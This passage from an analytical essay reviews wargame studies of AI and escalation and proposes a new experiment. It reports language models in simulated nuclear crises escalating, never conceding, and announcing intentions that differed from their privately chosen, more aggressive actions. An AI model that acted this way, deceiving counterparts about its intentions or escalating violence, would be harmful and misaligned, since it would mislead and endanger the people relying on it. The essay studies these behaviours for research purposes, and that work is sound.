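The script is a bigger limitation for studying mutual adaptation, because Purple escalated in every round whatever the players did. In the drone-boat example, escalation depended on how strongly both sides replied, but CSIS measured only Green's replies. Purple's AI also existed only as a description in a briefing, so it could not learn or malfunction.

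### RAND's game with thinking machines

RAND had run an earlier game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. In the game's conventional conflict, players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and they changed these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

These two findings may be connected. A commander who lets a ship fire without asking has given up some of the power to back down, which makes the threat more believable but also makes an unwanted shot more likely. In experimental work on nuclear weapons, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz similarly found that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

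RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that sinking a crewed ship kills sailors, which their government would find hard to ignore. However, replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily make a country look less committed to its allies. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a fleet pulls back 50 kilometres to calm a crisis, the other side's software might classify the movement as a shift to a better firing position.

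RAND calls this work exploratory. One game can reveal a route to accidental war that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how often a real crisis would follow that route. The result also depends on what the designers assumed about the machines. For example, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, represented AI by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game. If a game's rules let a machine fire before its owner can react, some accidental escalation in play is almost certain.

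Researchers may learn little about escalation from even a good combat game. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that military and political questions need such different information that a single game can hardly explore both rigorously. Designers need accurate ranges and numbers for a game about missile stocks, but for one about deterrence they need information about what a government fears. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that only a few wargames so far have been designed to build up knowledge from one game to the next.

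### Language models in command

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for games between language models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study's results as showing that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

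Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most elaborate of the recent studies. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assesses the situation, its rival's honesty and its own judgement.
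2. It predicts the rival's next move.
3. It announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which may be different. It picks from 30 options that range from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The simulation reveals both actions at once, and moves territory towards the side that acted more forcefully.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions available. When one side made a nuclear-level move, its rival de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

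Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, but won 75 per cent of its games with a time limit. In half of its open-ended games it went no further than roughly nuclear posturing, whereas with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening strategic strikes. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the two effects cannot be fully separated. He also says that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about every finding.

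### How much the rules explain

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The more forceful side gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that concedes therefore loses territory unless its rival concedes even more, which may be why no model chose a concession.

Every nuclear-level action in the simulation also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming up to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. If the chance is 10 per cent per action, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65 per cent. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action both times, but it had no chance to explain because each accident came on the last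 turn of a game. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne uses such differences to answer critics who think the Cold War setting primed the models to escalate. The differences show that the setting did not determine how every model played, but it could still have made all three more aggressive than they would have been in another setting.

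In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore suspect that the models' goals matter most. They ran a similar crisis in which models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. When the models also set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear war. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the lack of a menu explains the difference from Payne's results.

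Another explanation is the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published writing on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Their more cautious private discussions rarely reach the training data.

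League and Dawson propose an experiment to compare these explanations. It would use one model and one scenario, and vary only whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

### Small changes to the question

Other studies ask models for a single decision, so researchers can repeat the test far more often. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a game. The country could win immediately by launching a nuclear weapon at an opponent that had none. In one version, the country was already winning easily and had no need to launch.

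With the military situation unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs of that version when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the English prompt also told Claude to write its analysis in English, and was 37 per cent when the prompt asked for the analysis in Japanese instead.

In Touchent's tests, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language, but in Payne's games it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. The difference probably arose because Touchent told the model that the country's leaders expected to win and that there would be no retaliation.

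Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM in 23 per cent, the highest. Three models did so more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

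A model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A staff officer who consulted such a model only once could mistake a random variation for its usual answer.

These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because they are shares of answers, while Payne's are shares of games. A player with a 10 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear option each turn has an 88 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns, so the two kinds of rate are not comparable.

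### Reacting within a game

None of these studies tests two systems that keep adapting to each other over many games.

| Study | Who decides | Opponent | Length | Can the opponent react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 29 people | Scripted | Three rounds | No |
| Payne | Three language models | Another model or a copy | Up to 40 turns | Yes |
| League and Dawson | Language models | Another model | Several turns | Yes |
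| Touchent | Nine language models | Fixed history | One decision | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight language models | None | One decision | No |

In Payne's games, each model had a record of its rival's behaviour that gave more weight to recent turns and major betrayals. This let models react within a game, but the record covered only that game, and the models were not retrained between games. The programs in the Go and Core War experiments, by contrast, could build on many earlier rounds.

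Even within a game, the models often adapted badly. Seventy per cent of Claude's actions in the middle range of severity were more aggressive than it had announced. Its rivals had records showing this pattern but did not adjust to it.

The models could also rely too heavily on an opponent's past behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited this reputation and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini's forecast failed because it relied on behaviour that changed as the deadline approached.

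Speed also played no part in these games, because both models could finish their analysis before the next turn. The games test how models judge a crisis, but not whether machines would act too fast for people to stop them.

### People compared with models

The CSIS players looked for diplomatic ways out and stayed below the nuclear threshold, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game and never made a concession. The games' rules differed too much to conclude from this that people are more careful than machines. The CSIS players had orders to limit the risk of a wider war, and they played three rounds without a territorial score. Payne's models could play up to 40 turns and gained territory by escalating. Swapping the rules might have made the experts fight harder and the models act more carefully.

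The study by Lamparth and colleagues is a better comparison because people and models faced the same crisis. It supports a narrower claim, that models can be more aggressive than experts, depending on the scenario. RAND's game shows that human players can also escalate by accident when their weapons react quickly.

The lack of real stakes affects both human players and AI models. People face no real consequences for starting a nuclear war in a game, and League and Dawson say games give them a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers that human restraint may be less reliable than it seems, since no crisis between great powers has yet been severe enough to break it.

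Running more games would not solve this problem for language models. Every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs measure that model precisely but may still mislead about anything else. In some Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have repeated history instead of responding to the game. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models and not about human conflict. This evidence is still useful if governments consult such models, but it is weak evidence about a radar or a drone boat that runs quite different software.

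### The missing experiment

A direct test of mutual adaptation would need two sensing-and-strike networks that both learn, human commanders who can overrule them, and enough repetition for each side to respond to the other's changes. It could use simulated patrols in a disputed strait:

1. Two teams of officers each command a patrol. Their software identifies contacts, recommends replies and, in some games, fires without asking.
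2. Both teams lose heavily if the patrols start a war, and neither gains points simply for using more force.
3. After each game, each team's engineers update its software with data from its own sensors. The other team doesn't learn what changed, or whether anything did.
4. The same teams meet again, perhaps ten times.

Some pairs of teams would keep the same software throughout, so that researchers could separate the effect of mutual adaptation from that of automation. Other pairs would update their software but require an officer to approve every shot. The researchers would record how many shots each side fired in reply to each of the other's shots, and how long people took to intervene.

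Outside forecasters, some with access to both sides' software, could predict the course of each game. If access greatly improved their forecasts, secrecy would be a large part of the problem. To test for sensitivity to small differences, the researchers could also replay a game using the officers' recorded decisions and changing only one sensor reading by a tiny amount. They would measure brittleness by testing each side's software against a new opponent trained to beat it.

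Such an experiment would be expensive. If accidental wars happened in 10 per cent of pairs with fixed software and 25 per cent of pairs whose software kept updating, the researchers would need about 100 pairs of teams in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With three officers to a team, that is 1,200 people for the two conditions. Language models could play the officers in early trials, since they can complete hundreds of games in hours, but people would have to play the final version.

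The officers would know that nobody could die. If this made all of them more willing to shoot, the experiment would overstate how often accidental wars happen, but it could still show whether mutual adaptation makes such wars more common.
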